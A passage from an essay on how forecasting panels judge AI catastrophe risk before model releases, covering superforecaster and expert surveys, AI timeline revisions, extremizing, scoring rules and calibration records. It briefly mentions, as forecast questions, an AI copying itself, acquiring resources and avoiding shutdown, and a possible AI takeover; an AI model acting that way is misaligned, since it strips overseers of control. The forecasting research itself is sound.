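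The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to narrow the gap by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger explained that the sceptics expected to learn little because they gave such a finding about a 1% chance, although it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%.

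The two sides agreed about more than you would expect from the headline figures. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the concerned gave 40%. But they disagreed about how soon AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

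Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to starting assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The two groups read the same evidence differently, and the factor in the extremizing formula was not meant to represent that kind of difference.

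One result gives some support to the view that judges hold separate evidence. The questions that would most inform the concerned group were mostly about whether researchers could make AI systems behave as intended, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. A panel with members from both groups would at least look for different evidence. But for both groups, a highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. People who treat their colleagues' opinions as evidence will tend to change their forecasts together, and a formula that treats each person as a separate source will count the same news many times.

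### Who sits on the panels and what they see

The institute now runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), with a broader expert group than the 2023 experiment had. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at think tanks, along with 58 superforecasters.

The experts' and superforecasters' views on this panel have moved closer. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports both groups' ratings of how much AI would matter by 2040. The ratings use a ten-level scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. The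 superforecasters now expect some milestones earlier than the experts do.

When forecasters agree because they have seen the same evidence, that is a reason to extremize less, meaning to push their combined forecast less far toward 0% or 100%. In 2022, a superforecaster and an AI expert at least had different ways of thinking. If both have since changed their forecasts because they watched the same models improve, the second opinion adds less than it did then.

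AI risk judges can also be wrong together. The same survey asked for the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that the best AI model could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

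*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much more alarming estimates from a Delphi study of 272 experts. In a Delphi study, experts give anonymous judgments over several rounds and see each other's answers in between. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if organisations continued their existing practices. The highest estimate, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

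The experts were partly self-selected. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people, including some nominated by other participants, and 163 completed the survey. The remaining experts came through professional networks and a public form for self-nomination. Each expert rated the severity only of risks they claimed to know about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. People who choose to study a danger tend to think it serious, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the figures.

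The answer format also matters. Experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. An even spread can mean "no idea", just as an answer of 50% can, and it would have given catastrophe 20%, almost the same as the highest figures in the study. The experts weren't simply spreading their points evenly, because their average severity for the worst risks was about 3.5, rather than the 3 an even spread gives. But dividing points among five levels makes a probability like 0.1% feel unnatural.

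The top level also covered very different events, including more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses and severe damage to democratic institutions. The 2022 tournament and the adversarial collaboration had used much stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, and their estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Some of the difference between these studies' estimates is therefore due to the different questions they used.

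In the second and third rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's answers, and their own earlier answers were already filled in. The charts encourage people to move towards the group, and the pre-filled answers encourage them to keep what they had. Neither effect makes the final answers wrong, but 272 such answers amount to far fewer than 272 separate pieces of evidence. The formula that Lichtendahl and colleagues derived for equally informed judges gives 272 people a total weight of only about 2 if their evidence has a correlation of 0.5.

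Treating the risks as independent would be just as misleading. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years. Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference because the catastrophes probably have common causes.

### A surprise in November 2026

The AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts when AI will be able to automate AI research, provides an unusually clean test because it publishes and revises its forecasts in public. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that their forecasts had barely changed, although better modelling had made them "somewhat more confident", but they changed their minds less than three months later.

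The main cause was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Kokotajlo, who expected rapid progress soonest, had given even odds that AI would replace the best human AI researchers before 2029. All the authors now thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development.

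Many others revised their forecasts in the same month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months, and that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as early as 2027. Many people remained sceptical.

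One surprise doesn't prove a shared error, since events with a 4% chance should happen one time in 25. The case for a shared error is stronger because people had repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human 24 hours. By March a new model had raised the figure from about 5 hours to about 12, though with a wide margin of error, and Cotra called the prediction "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and found that superforecasters and the public had been furthest below the actual results, while AI experts had been somewhat closer.

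Leaders of AI companies were the main exception in Todd's review because they had been slightly too optimistic. They may have seen unreleased models, which would be separate evidence, but they also have products to sell. An outsider in 2025 could not easily have told which reason explained their optimism.

Forecasters' errors also went in different directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed a survey of 421 volunteers, mostly early in their careers and unusually worried about AI. Their median forecast for a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They overestimated progress on one coding test but underestimated it on a test of hacking skills, where they expected 62% and the best model reached 82%. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high,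 which it did.

These last two questions are closest to what a release panel has to judge, and even a worried group's forecasts were too low on both. OpenAI first applied its High safeguards in biology as a precaution, so on the OpenAI question the forecasters may have misjudged the company's caution as well as its models. Epoch AI also found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate overall than those who expected it later.

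If judges share a known lean, the remedy is to shift their forecasts in the opposite direction. Extremizing can't do this, because it pushes forecasts further in the direction the judges have already moved. The November 2026 revisions create a new version of the problem. Lifland and colleagues compared several methods of predicting when AI would replace human researchers, and most gave dates in 2027. But some of these methods start from METR's estimate of the speed-up, and another extends a graph from Anthropic. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3-fold and 3-fold. If its central figure is too high, the new forecasts will be wrong together, this time by predicting too much progress.

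A mistake about the pace of AI also matters less to a release panel than it did to the tournament, because the panel can test the finished model instead of guessing how capable it will be. Pace is more clearly connected to estimates of long-run risk. When the superforecasters of 2022 assumed that human-level AI would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100. That would still leave them below the experts' 3%, so the pace of progress explains only part of the gap.

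### Splitting a risk into steps

Risk modellers try to avoid relying on shared opinions by asking smaller questions. SaferAI, a French non-profit, has built quantitative models that divide a cyberattack into stages and estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. Someone who investigates criminal groups can then estimate the number of attackers, and someone who defends networks can estimate their chance of success, without either needing an opinion about AI catastrophe.

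Assigning each step of a risk estimate to a different specialist can reveal evidence that an overall estimate would hide. It also lets errors cancel if they are independent. Suppose a harm requires five steps, each with a real probability of 40% given the ones before it, so the overall risk is 1.0%. If each specialist is wrong by a factor of 1.5, some too high and some too low, the combined estimate will typically be off by a factor of about 2.5. But if all five are too high, they each report 60% and the combined estimate is 7.8%, and if all five are too low, it is 0.13%. A shared bias that would change a single overall estimate by a factor of 1.5 changes the combined estimate by a factor of 7.6, which is enough to reverse the decision at most thresholds a company might choose.

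Such a bias could arise if several specialists rely on the same test of the model's abilities, or if each drifts towards 50% because their step feels uncertain. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published the best-known calculation of this type, multiplying six probabilities to reach about 5% for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. If each probability was a fifth too high, the right answer was 1.7%. One participant in the 2022 tournament recalled that some people in their group had borrowed Carlsmith's steps and put in their own numbers. Their answers could differ but still share any mistake in his list of steps, such as an omitted route to catastrophe.

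The steps may also depend on each other. In the simplified version of *Dissolving AI Risk*, two independent steps, each equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance, gave an overall risk of 25%. If one unknown fact, such as how good the model is at deceiving people, sets both steps at 10% or both at 90%, the overall risk is either 1% or 81%, which averages 41%. The extra 16 percentage points come from a connection between the steps that nobody was asked to estimate, rather than from any specialist's error.

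Step-by-step models are most useful when different people estimate different steps from different data, and when someone is responsible for asking what could make several steps go wrong together. If the same few experts estimate every step, the model mostly combines what they already believed.

### Outcomes that would settle the question

The answers alone can't show whether judges hold separate evidence, but answers with outcomes can. An analyst could take many resolved questions about AI and fit

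log-odds of the event = c + a × mean log-odds of the judges.

If a is above 1, the average was not extreme enough and extremizing would have helped. If a is below 1, the average was already too extreme. The constant c measures a bias that the whole panel shares, and is positive if, after allowing for a, the events happened more often than the judges expected. Correcting for c is different from correcting for a, but people who argue about extremizing often discuss only a.

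To explain the value of a, researchers would need forecasts made before the judges talked to each other and a record of what each judge had read. LEAP's regular surveys could supply many resolved questions, and Saeri and colleagues have published their data. A better approach would be an experiment in which some panels share a full set of test results and others have the same results split among their members. If the best a is much higher for the panels with split results, overlapping evidence is what limits pooling. If both types of panel make the same mistakes, the problem is how people interpret the tests.

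More of the 2022 tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, but single outcomes may be less informative than they seem. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that human-level AI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The result would favour the experts by nine to one if he does, but the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one if he doesn't.

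To test whether judges of AI releases share the same errors, companies would need to ask them about events more common than catastrophes, such as whether outsiders will break a model's safeguards within 90 days or find a dangerous ability that the company's tests had missed. Ten such questions on each of 20 releases would give 200 outcomes, enough to detect a shared bias of about ten percentage points if the outcomes were independent. But forecast errors on questions about the same model are likely to be correlated, so a company would probably need many more than 20 releases.

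## Whether scoring can identify good forecasters of rare disasters

A company can reward good forecasters only if it can identify them. In the example of 1,000 releases, the sharp forecaster (9% for 100 models, about 0.11% for the rest) saved the company 350 compared with the hedged one (1% for every model). Yet their Brier scores were only about 7% apart, so someone who looked only at the scores would think the two were about equally good.

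### Scores built from decision thresholds

*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) provides a method that explains why the Brier scores are so close. The method starts with a score for a single decision threshold, θ. A forecaster loses θ for a false alarm, 1 − θ for a miss, and nothing for a forecast on the right side of the threshold. With θ at 2%, a miss counts 49 times as much as a false alarm. This matches a company with C = 1 and L = 50, which loses 50 through a miss, 49 more than it would have lost by holding the model.

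Schervish (1989) proved that, with minor exceptions, every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events is a weighted average of these single-threshold scores. The philosopher Levinstein interprets the theorem to mean that a proper score is the loss people can expect from acting on a probability, averaged over the decisions they might face. The Brier score gives every threshold from 0 to 1 the same weight.

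| Decision threshold | Hedged forecaster's mean loss | Sharp forecaster's mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 0.2% | 0.0020 | 0.0012 |
| 2% | 0.0098 | 0.0028 |
| 5% | 0.0095 | 0.0055 |
| 20% | 0.0080 | 0.0080 |

The two forecasters lead to different decisions only when the threshold is between 0.11% and 9%. The company holds every model if the threshold is lower and releases every model if it is higher, whichever forecaster it uses. Because the Brier score weights all thresholds equally, more than 90% of its weight falls on thresholds where the choice of forecaster makes no difference.

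A graph of these losses against the threshold is called a Murphy diagram, after Allan Murphy. If one forecaster's line is never above the other's, as here, no proper score can rank that forecaster lower. If the lines cross, the ranking depends on which thresholds matter most.

A company can choose the weights to suit its own decisions. Suppose its directors agree that C is 1 but disagree on whether L is 50 or 500. If they spread the weight evenly over thresholds from 0.2% to 2%, the hedged forecaster would score 0.0081 and the sharp one 0.0020. Misses count far more than false alarms in this score, but it is still proper, so forecasters can't expect to gain by exaggerating the risk.

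Putting all the weight on one threshold would go too far, because forecasters would have no reason to distinguish between probabilities on the same side of it. At a threshold of 2%, for example, forecasts of 3% and 90% would always get the same score. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers describe a family of scores with two adjustable numbers that set where the weight is centred and how widely it spreads. They warn that when the weight is too concentrated, very different forecasts get nearly equal scores.

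### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so a lower score is better. Like the Brier score, it is proper, but it penalises a confident miss much more heavily.

| Forecast for a model that proves harmful | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9801 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.9980 | 6.9 |
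| 0.0001% | 0.999998 | 13.8 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

The logarithmic score weights each threshold θ by 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is largest near 0 and 1. That suits rare harms, where the important thresholds are low. In the example of 1,000 releases, the sharp forecaster's mean score is 0.038, about a third lower than the hedged forecaster's 0.056. With the Brier score, the difference is 7%.

The choice of scoring rule can change which forecasters look competent. Merkle and Steyvers compared ten people who had all forecast the same 21 world events. One of them, who tended to give extreme probabilities, came third on the Brier score but last on the logarithmic score. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.15, although with ten forecasters a few changes of place can greatly affect the correlation.

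Researchers disagree about whether a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens should be penalized so heavily that their other forecasts can never make up for it. The penalty seems reasonable for release decisions, since a company that believed the 0% would have released the model however terrible the possible harm. A forecaster who said 0.1% should be judged less harshly, because some models with a real risk of 0.1% will cause harm.

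### How long a record must be

Logarithmic scores also show how much evidence a record contains. The difference between two forecasters' total scores is the logarithm of the odds by which the outcomes favour one over the other. Suppose one forecaster gives every model a 1% chance of causing harm and another gives every model 0.1%. Each harmful release multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 10, and each harmless one multiplies them by 0.991. If the true risk is 1%, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by

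0.01 × ln 10 + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) = 0.0141

per release. Odds of 20 to 1 have a logarithm of about 3.0, so reaching them takes about 210 releases on average. If the true risk is 0.1%, the outcomes favour the second forecaster, but more slowly, and reaching 20 to 1 takes about 445. To separate forecasts of 0.1% and 0.01%, a company would need about 2,100 releases if the higher figure were right and 4,500 if the lower one were.

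These averages make the task look easier than it is. If the true risk is 1%, 210 releases have a 12% chance of causing no harm, and the outcomes would then favour the wrong forecaster by about 7 to 1. The odds reach 20 to 1 in favour of the right one only if at least three releases cause harm, which happens about 35% of the time. With 430 releases, the chance of reaching those odds rises to about 80%. All these figures assume that the releases are independent and equally risky.

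Forecasters of more ordinary events can show their skill sooner. According to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes about 100 separate questions to distinguish consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones.

Acting on good forecasts makes the forecasters' records less informative. If the company saw the outcome for every model, it would need about 170 models, on average, to favour the sharp forecaster over the hedged one by 20 to 1. But if it doesn't release the models that the sharp forecaster puts at 9% risk, it sees outcomes only for those put at 0.11%, and it needs about 460 of them.

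Calculating these odds means assuming that one of the two forecasters is exactly right. A company that doesn't want to assume this can use the Diebold–Mariano test, which compares the average difference between two forecasters' scores with how much that difference varies. In the example, the sharp forecaster's expected lead would become significant at the one-sided 5% level after roughly 410 releases with the logarithmic score, 480 with the score for a 2% threshold, and 1,140 with the Brier score.

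*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) partly explains why the logarithmic score does better than a score designed for the company's own threshold. When one of two forecasts is exactly right, no test can identify it more reliably than one based on the odds just described, and a test based on logarithmic scores comes close. In the paper's simulations, scores that emphasised extreme events generally did no better. A company could therefore use the logarithmic score to find out which forecaster knows more, and a threshold score to work out how much that knowledge is worth.

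### Judging forecasters only after disasters

People often ask how good a forecast was only after a disaster. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter after they failed to warn the public of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The scientists won their appeal, but people who followed the case had already learned that a missed warning could lead to prison.

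If people judge forecasts only after catastrophes, always predicting a catastrophe becomes a good strategy. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each drawn from a bell curve whose centre varied. One forecaster knew the centre, another always predicted the long-run average, and an "extremist" knew the centre but added 2.5 to every forecast. Over all outcomes, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the first forecaster, 0.99 for the second and 6.96 for the extremist. For the highest 5% of outcomes, the errors were 2.12, 4.30 and 1.61, so the extremist did best.

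The same thing happens in the example of 1,000 releases. Suppose an alarmist gives every model a 50% chance of causing harm. On the ten harmful releases alone, the alarmist has a mean logarithmic score of 0.69, against 2.8 for the sharp forecaster and 4.6 for the hedged one. Over all 1,000, the alarmist still scores 0.69, but the sharp forecaster scores 0.038 and the hedged one 0.056.

A milder version is to count every release but give the harmful ones extra weight. This sounds like a sensible way to reflect the cost of a miss, but it makes the score improper. If harmful releases count w times as much as harmless ones, the best report for someone who believes p is

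wp/(wp + 1 − p),

which multiplies the odds of harm by w. With w = 50, a forecaster who believes 1% does best by reporting 34%. The company would be paying its judges to make a precautionary shift. To take account of costly misses without rewarding exaggeration, it should put the extra weight on low thresholds.

Evaluators can also safely group cases by forecast instead of by outcome, as an ordinary calibration check does. The dilemma is worst when events are hard to predict. In the simulations, when forecasters had strong evidence about each outcome, the honest forecaster scored best even on the extreme cases.

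*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same incentive in retail. When a shop sells out of strawberries by midday, managers ask whether anyone predicted the demand. A forecaster who expects to be questioned only on such days can exaggerate demand freely, because nobody checks the forecasts for other days. An AI company that reviews its panel's forecasts only after an incident gives its judges the same incentive.

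### What a single prize rewards

Even a proper score can encourage dishonest forecasts if only the best scorer wins anything. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) showed that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than their actual beliefs.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows how a forecaster can improve their chance of winning by exaggerating. Suppose two forecasters believe an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If the first instead reports more than 90%, they win if the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance.

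When forecasters compete for a prize and the event is a rare harm, they have an incentive to report probabilities ever closer to zero. If the true risk is 1% and a contest covers 20 releases, someone who says 0% every time has an 82% chance of beating someone who honestly says 1%. The logarithmic score doesn't help, since a forecaster with an infinitely bad score is no worse off than one who narrowly misses the prize.

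The winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games explained that he had modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. In the Good Judgment Project, the top 2% of forecasters received the title of superforecaster and a paid trip to a conference, so forecasters there also had a reason to care about rank.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) showed that a contest can also reward hedging. Suppose one forecaster knows whether each event has a 10% or a 90% chance, while the rivals know nothing and say 50%. The informed forecaster can improve their chance of winning by reporting 30% and 70%, which lowers their average score but makes them less likely to lose through bad luck. Adding more events doesn't remove this incentive.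 Monroe and colleagues also found that two contestants will be roughly honest if both think they could win and neither is sure what the other will report.

Exaggeration can sometimes improve the pooled forecast. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts was more accurate than one of honest forecasts, presumably because the exaggeration offset averaging's pull towards the middle. But a panel that also extremizes its average would correct for that pull twice.

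Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest can guarantee strict incentives for honesty if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. Their remedy is a lottery in which better scores buy better chances. With n forecasters and scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better, each forecaster's chance of winning is

(1/n) × (1 + own score − average score of the others).

Since a forecaster's chance of winning rises in step with a proper score, forecasters do best by being honest. When there are many independent events, the organiser can run one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of events grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win.

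With rare harms and Brier-scored lotteries, the sharp forecaster would beat the hedged one over 1,000 releases only about 51% of the time, and would need more than five million releases for a 95% chance of doing so. A company with a small panel could more simply pay each member according to their own score.

### Cooke's Classical Model

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed the Classical Model, a method for judging experts when the events that matter are too rare to score. Experts also answer "seed" questions from their field whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. They typically answer each question with three numbers, which they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

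The analysts then calculate two scores for each expert. The calibration score is a p-value, roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert's answers would look at least this badly calibrated by luck, as the supplement to *Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* explains. The information score is higher when an expert's ranges are narrower. An expert's weight in the pooled answer is the product of the two scores, and analysts can set the weight to zero for experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff.

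Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. For the first expert, one true answer falls below the 90% range and the other nine fall inside it, four below the median and five above, which gives a calibration score of about 0.68. The second expert's ranges are much narrower, and six true answers fall outside them, three on each side, which gives a score of about 0.002. The second expert would need nearly 400 times as much information as the first to earn the same weight. The model thus turns the advice to be sharp subject to calibration into a formula, in which narrow ranges add little weight unless the expert is well calibrated.

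The method has a longer record than most alternatives. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) counted 49 studies in which 516 experts made 6,508 assessments of seed questions, or about 13 each. The results give reason to be wary of confident experts, since fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 were statistically accurate (Colson and Cooke, *Expert elicitation*, 2018).

Colson and Cooke report in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that weighting experts by performance beat equal weighting in 32 of those 33 studies. But that comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test the results. Analysts can rarely test the weights on the questions they care about, so they set the weights with some of the seed questions and test them on the rest. Performance weighting does less well on the held-out questions, a loss that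 Colson and Cooke call an "out-of-sample penalty". Hanea and Nane also describe the method as fairly demanding to carry out in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*.

For AI releases, seed questions could include how many hours outside testers will need to break a model's safeguards, or how many novices out of 100 will complete a laboratory task with the model's help. A company could probably use the results to learn which judges are overconfident about its tests. But a judge who estimates those quantities well may still be unable to tell whether the chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand or one in a million.

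### Questions that resolve sooner

Short-run questions about AI have a similar weakness. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on them was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-run risk. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that individual participants failed to beat an algorithm that always predicted no change, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. A judge who dismisses every danger can do well on such questions for the same reason.

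Another approach is to look for early events that would change people's estimates of a later catastrophe. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and turned their suggestions into 75 questions. Eight forecasters, nearly all of them superforecasters, then estimated how likely each event was and how their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 would change if the event did or didn't happen. A question scored well if it was expected to change their estimates a lot, so a dramatic but very unlikely event scored badly.

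Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the study's new questions were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on forecasting sites. The most informative question in the study was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050, and it offered only 6.3% of the largest possible gain in information. The most informative one with a 2030 deadline offered 3.6% and was about AI systems cutting many people in a country off from things like their money or the vote. If forecasters' skill becomes apparent only after such events, they can't help a company decide what to release now.

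Conditional questions can test whether people change their minds as they said they would. This is a useful test of consistency, but two judges could both pass it while revising their forecasts in opposite directions.

Wording also matters when a forecast is conditional on a decision. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, give the example of forecasting COVID-19 deaths with and without a mask mandate. Someone who thinks masks save lives may still predict more deaths with a mandate, because governments are more likely to impose one when the epidemic is bad. Similarly, judges asked for the chance of harm if a company releases a model may give a low figure because they expect the company to release only models that pass its tests. Karger and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if someone took the decision immediately, with everything else unchanged.

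### Predicting other forecasters

Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring for questions that nobody can resolve in time. The organisers recruit people with good forecasting records, split them into independent groups, and reward each person for predicting the median forecast of another group. If everyone expects the others to work hard and report their best estimates, each person's best strategy is to do the same.

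In a test of the idea on questions with known answers, 1,284 people forecast things such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices a few weeks ahead. Some competed for prizes based on accuracy, some for prizes based on how closely they matched a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and the rest could win prizes awarded at random. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the random group. Reciprocal scoring therefore worked about as well as scoring against the truth, though it did slightly worse on a second measure that used people's full ranges.

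In a second study, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with strong records estimated how many American lives various COVID-19 policies would save. The teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83, and some of the ranking agreed with later research. But their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020, when the United States recorded about 379,000, and 110,000 in 2021, when it recorded 317,000 in the first nine months. The forecasters agreed with each other but still made a large error, which reciprocal scoring alone could not have revealed.

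Participants could also agree by copying a familiar figure, which is the winning strategy if everyone expects the rest to do the same. Karger and colleagues argue that this strategy fails if people know that at least one participant will do the work honestly. But several well-known estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe were exactly 5%, so a participant might reasonably expect even diligent forecasters to stay close to that number.

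In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock make a modest case for such methods, arguing that even slightly more accurate forecasts, covering only the next one to five years, could save a great many lives in expectation. Reciprocal scoring could also help expose lazy forecasters, since someone who hasn't thought about a question will struggle to predict the answers of people who have.

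Reciprocal scoring, which rewards judges for predicting another group's forecast, is least suitable when one judge knows something important that the others don't. Suppose a tester finds a dangerous ability and raises their own estimate from 1% to 10%, but expects the other group to miss it and stay at 1%. The tester will score best by reporting 1%. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely, so that somebody else will probably find the same evidence. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. That calculation doesn't apply to a confidential test result that only a few people inside the company have seen.

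## Whether caution survives the path from forecaster to decision maker

An honest forecast is of little use if somebody alters it before it reaches the decision maker, or if the decision maker has never said how much risk is too much. Defenders of the separate threshold tend to assume that neither problem will arise. Weather forecasters, intelligence agencies and the American space programme have all had trouble with one or the other.

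### Small chances of rain

*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared 14 months of rain probabilities from The Weather Channel, a private American broadcaster, with the rain that fell at 42 places. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but the low ones weren't. It rained on only 5.5% of the 4,930 occasions when the company gave a same-day chance of 20%.

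The usual explanation is that customers complained. *The weatherman is not a moron* (Curry, 2012) quotes an article by the forecaster Nate Silver, who wrote that people don't mind when a forecast of rain turns into a nice day, but curse the weatherman when unexpected rain ruins their picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the company, told Silver that with an unbiased forecast "we'd probably be in trouble". If complaints were the reason, the company was making a precautionary shift, mainly to protect itself.

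Bickel and Kim, who had worked closely with Rose, gave a more mundane explanation. The company's meteorologists edited a description rather than the probabilities themselves, for instance changing "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software then adjusted the numbers to match. Any chance of rain up to 29% counted as a dry forecast, so the software seems to have treated all low probabilities in much the same way.

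Both explanations could be true, because complaints would have given the company little reason to fix software that erred towards rain. The bias was worse in the warmer half of the year, when the average same-day forecast was 26% but it rained 18% of the time. That fits the story about picnics, but the forecasts were less skilful in those months anyway. The direct evidence for the complaints explanation is one executive's remark.

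Silver also described a different way of pleasing customers, in a passage that *Tut tut tut looks like rain* (Sharp, 2012) quotes at greater length. For years the company avoided forecasting exactly 50%, which might have seemed wishy-washy, and forecast 40% or 60% instead. In Bickel and Kim's data, forecasts for eight days ahead were 60% on 4,082 occasions and 50% on only 95. People who worry about their reputation sometimes hedge towards the middle, but they may also avoid it to look decisive.

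Someone who cancels a picnic whenever the chance of rain is above 10% would have cancelled on all those 20% days, when the real chance was about 5%. A viewer who noticed the bias could have corrected for it only by knowing which forecasts it affected. Dividing every forecast by four would have corrected the 20% forecasts but also turned a well-calibrated 40% into 10%.

### Timid analysts and overconfident officials

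Intelligence analysts also forecast for readers who may blame them later. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts had made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts were good at telling what would happen from what wouldn't, and 94% of their forecasts were on the right side of 50%. But they were underconfident, generally giving probabilities too close to 50%.

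The analysts hedged more on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policy makers. Their forecasts drifted towards 50% rather than making a precautionary shift. Mandel and Barnes suspect that a professional norm of caution was responsible, since the analysts had to defend their judgments to sceptical managers and officials. But the analysts gave few forecasts between 40% and 60%, so they weren't simply playing safe.

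Mandel and Barnes then recalibrated the forecasts with a formula equivalent to multiplying their log-odds by 2.2. The typical gap between forecast and observed frequency fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. A simpler version, which used only the probabilities already on the analysts' scale, reduced the gap to 4.6. They chose the factor of 2.2 because it worked best on these forecasts, so the gain on new ones would probably be smaller.

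A release panel could not safely copy the simpler version, which rounds 10% down to zero. Roughly half the events in the Canadian questions happened, so this rounding did little damage on average. But if the panel were judging a rare and terrible harm, a forecast of zero would fall below any decision threshold it set, however low.

Mandel and Barnes advised other agencies not to make their forecasts more extreme without first studying their own records. They also warned that readers may already correct the forecasts themselves. If a minister has learned to treat the analysts' 75% as 90%, and the agency starts printing 90% without explaining why, the minister may take it as near certainty.

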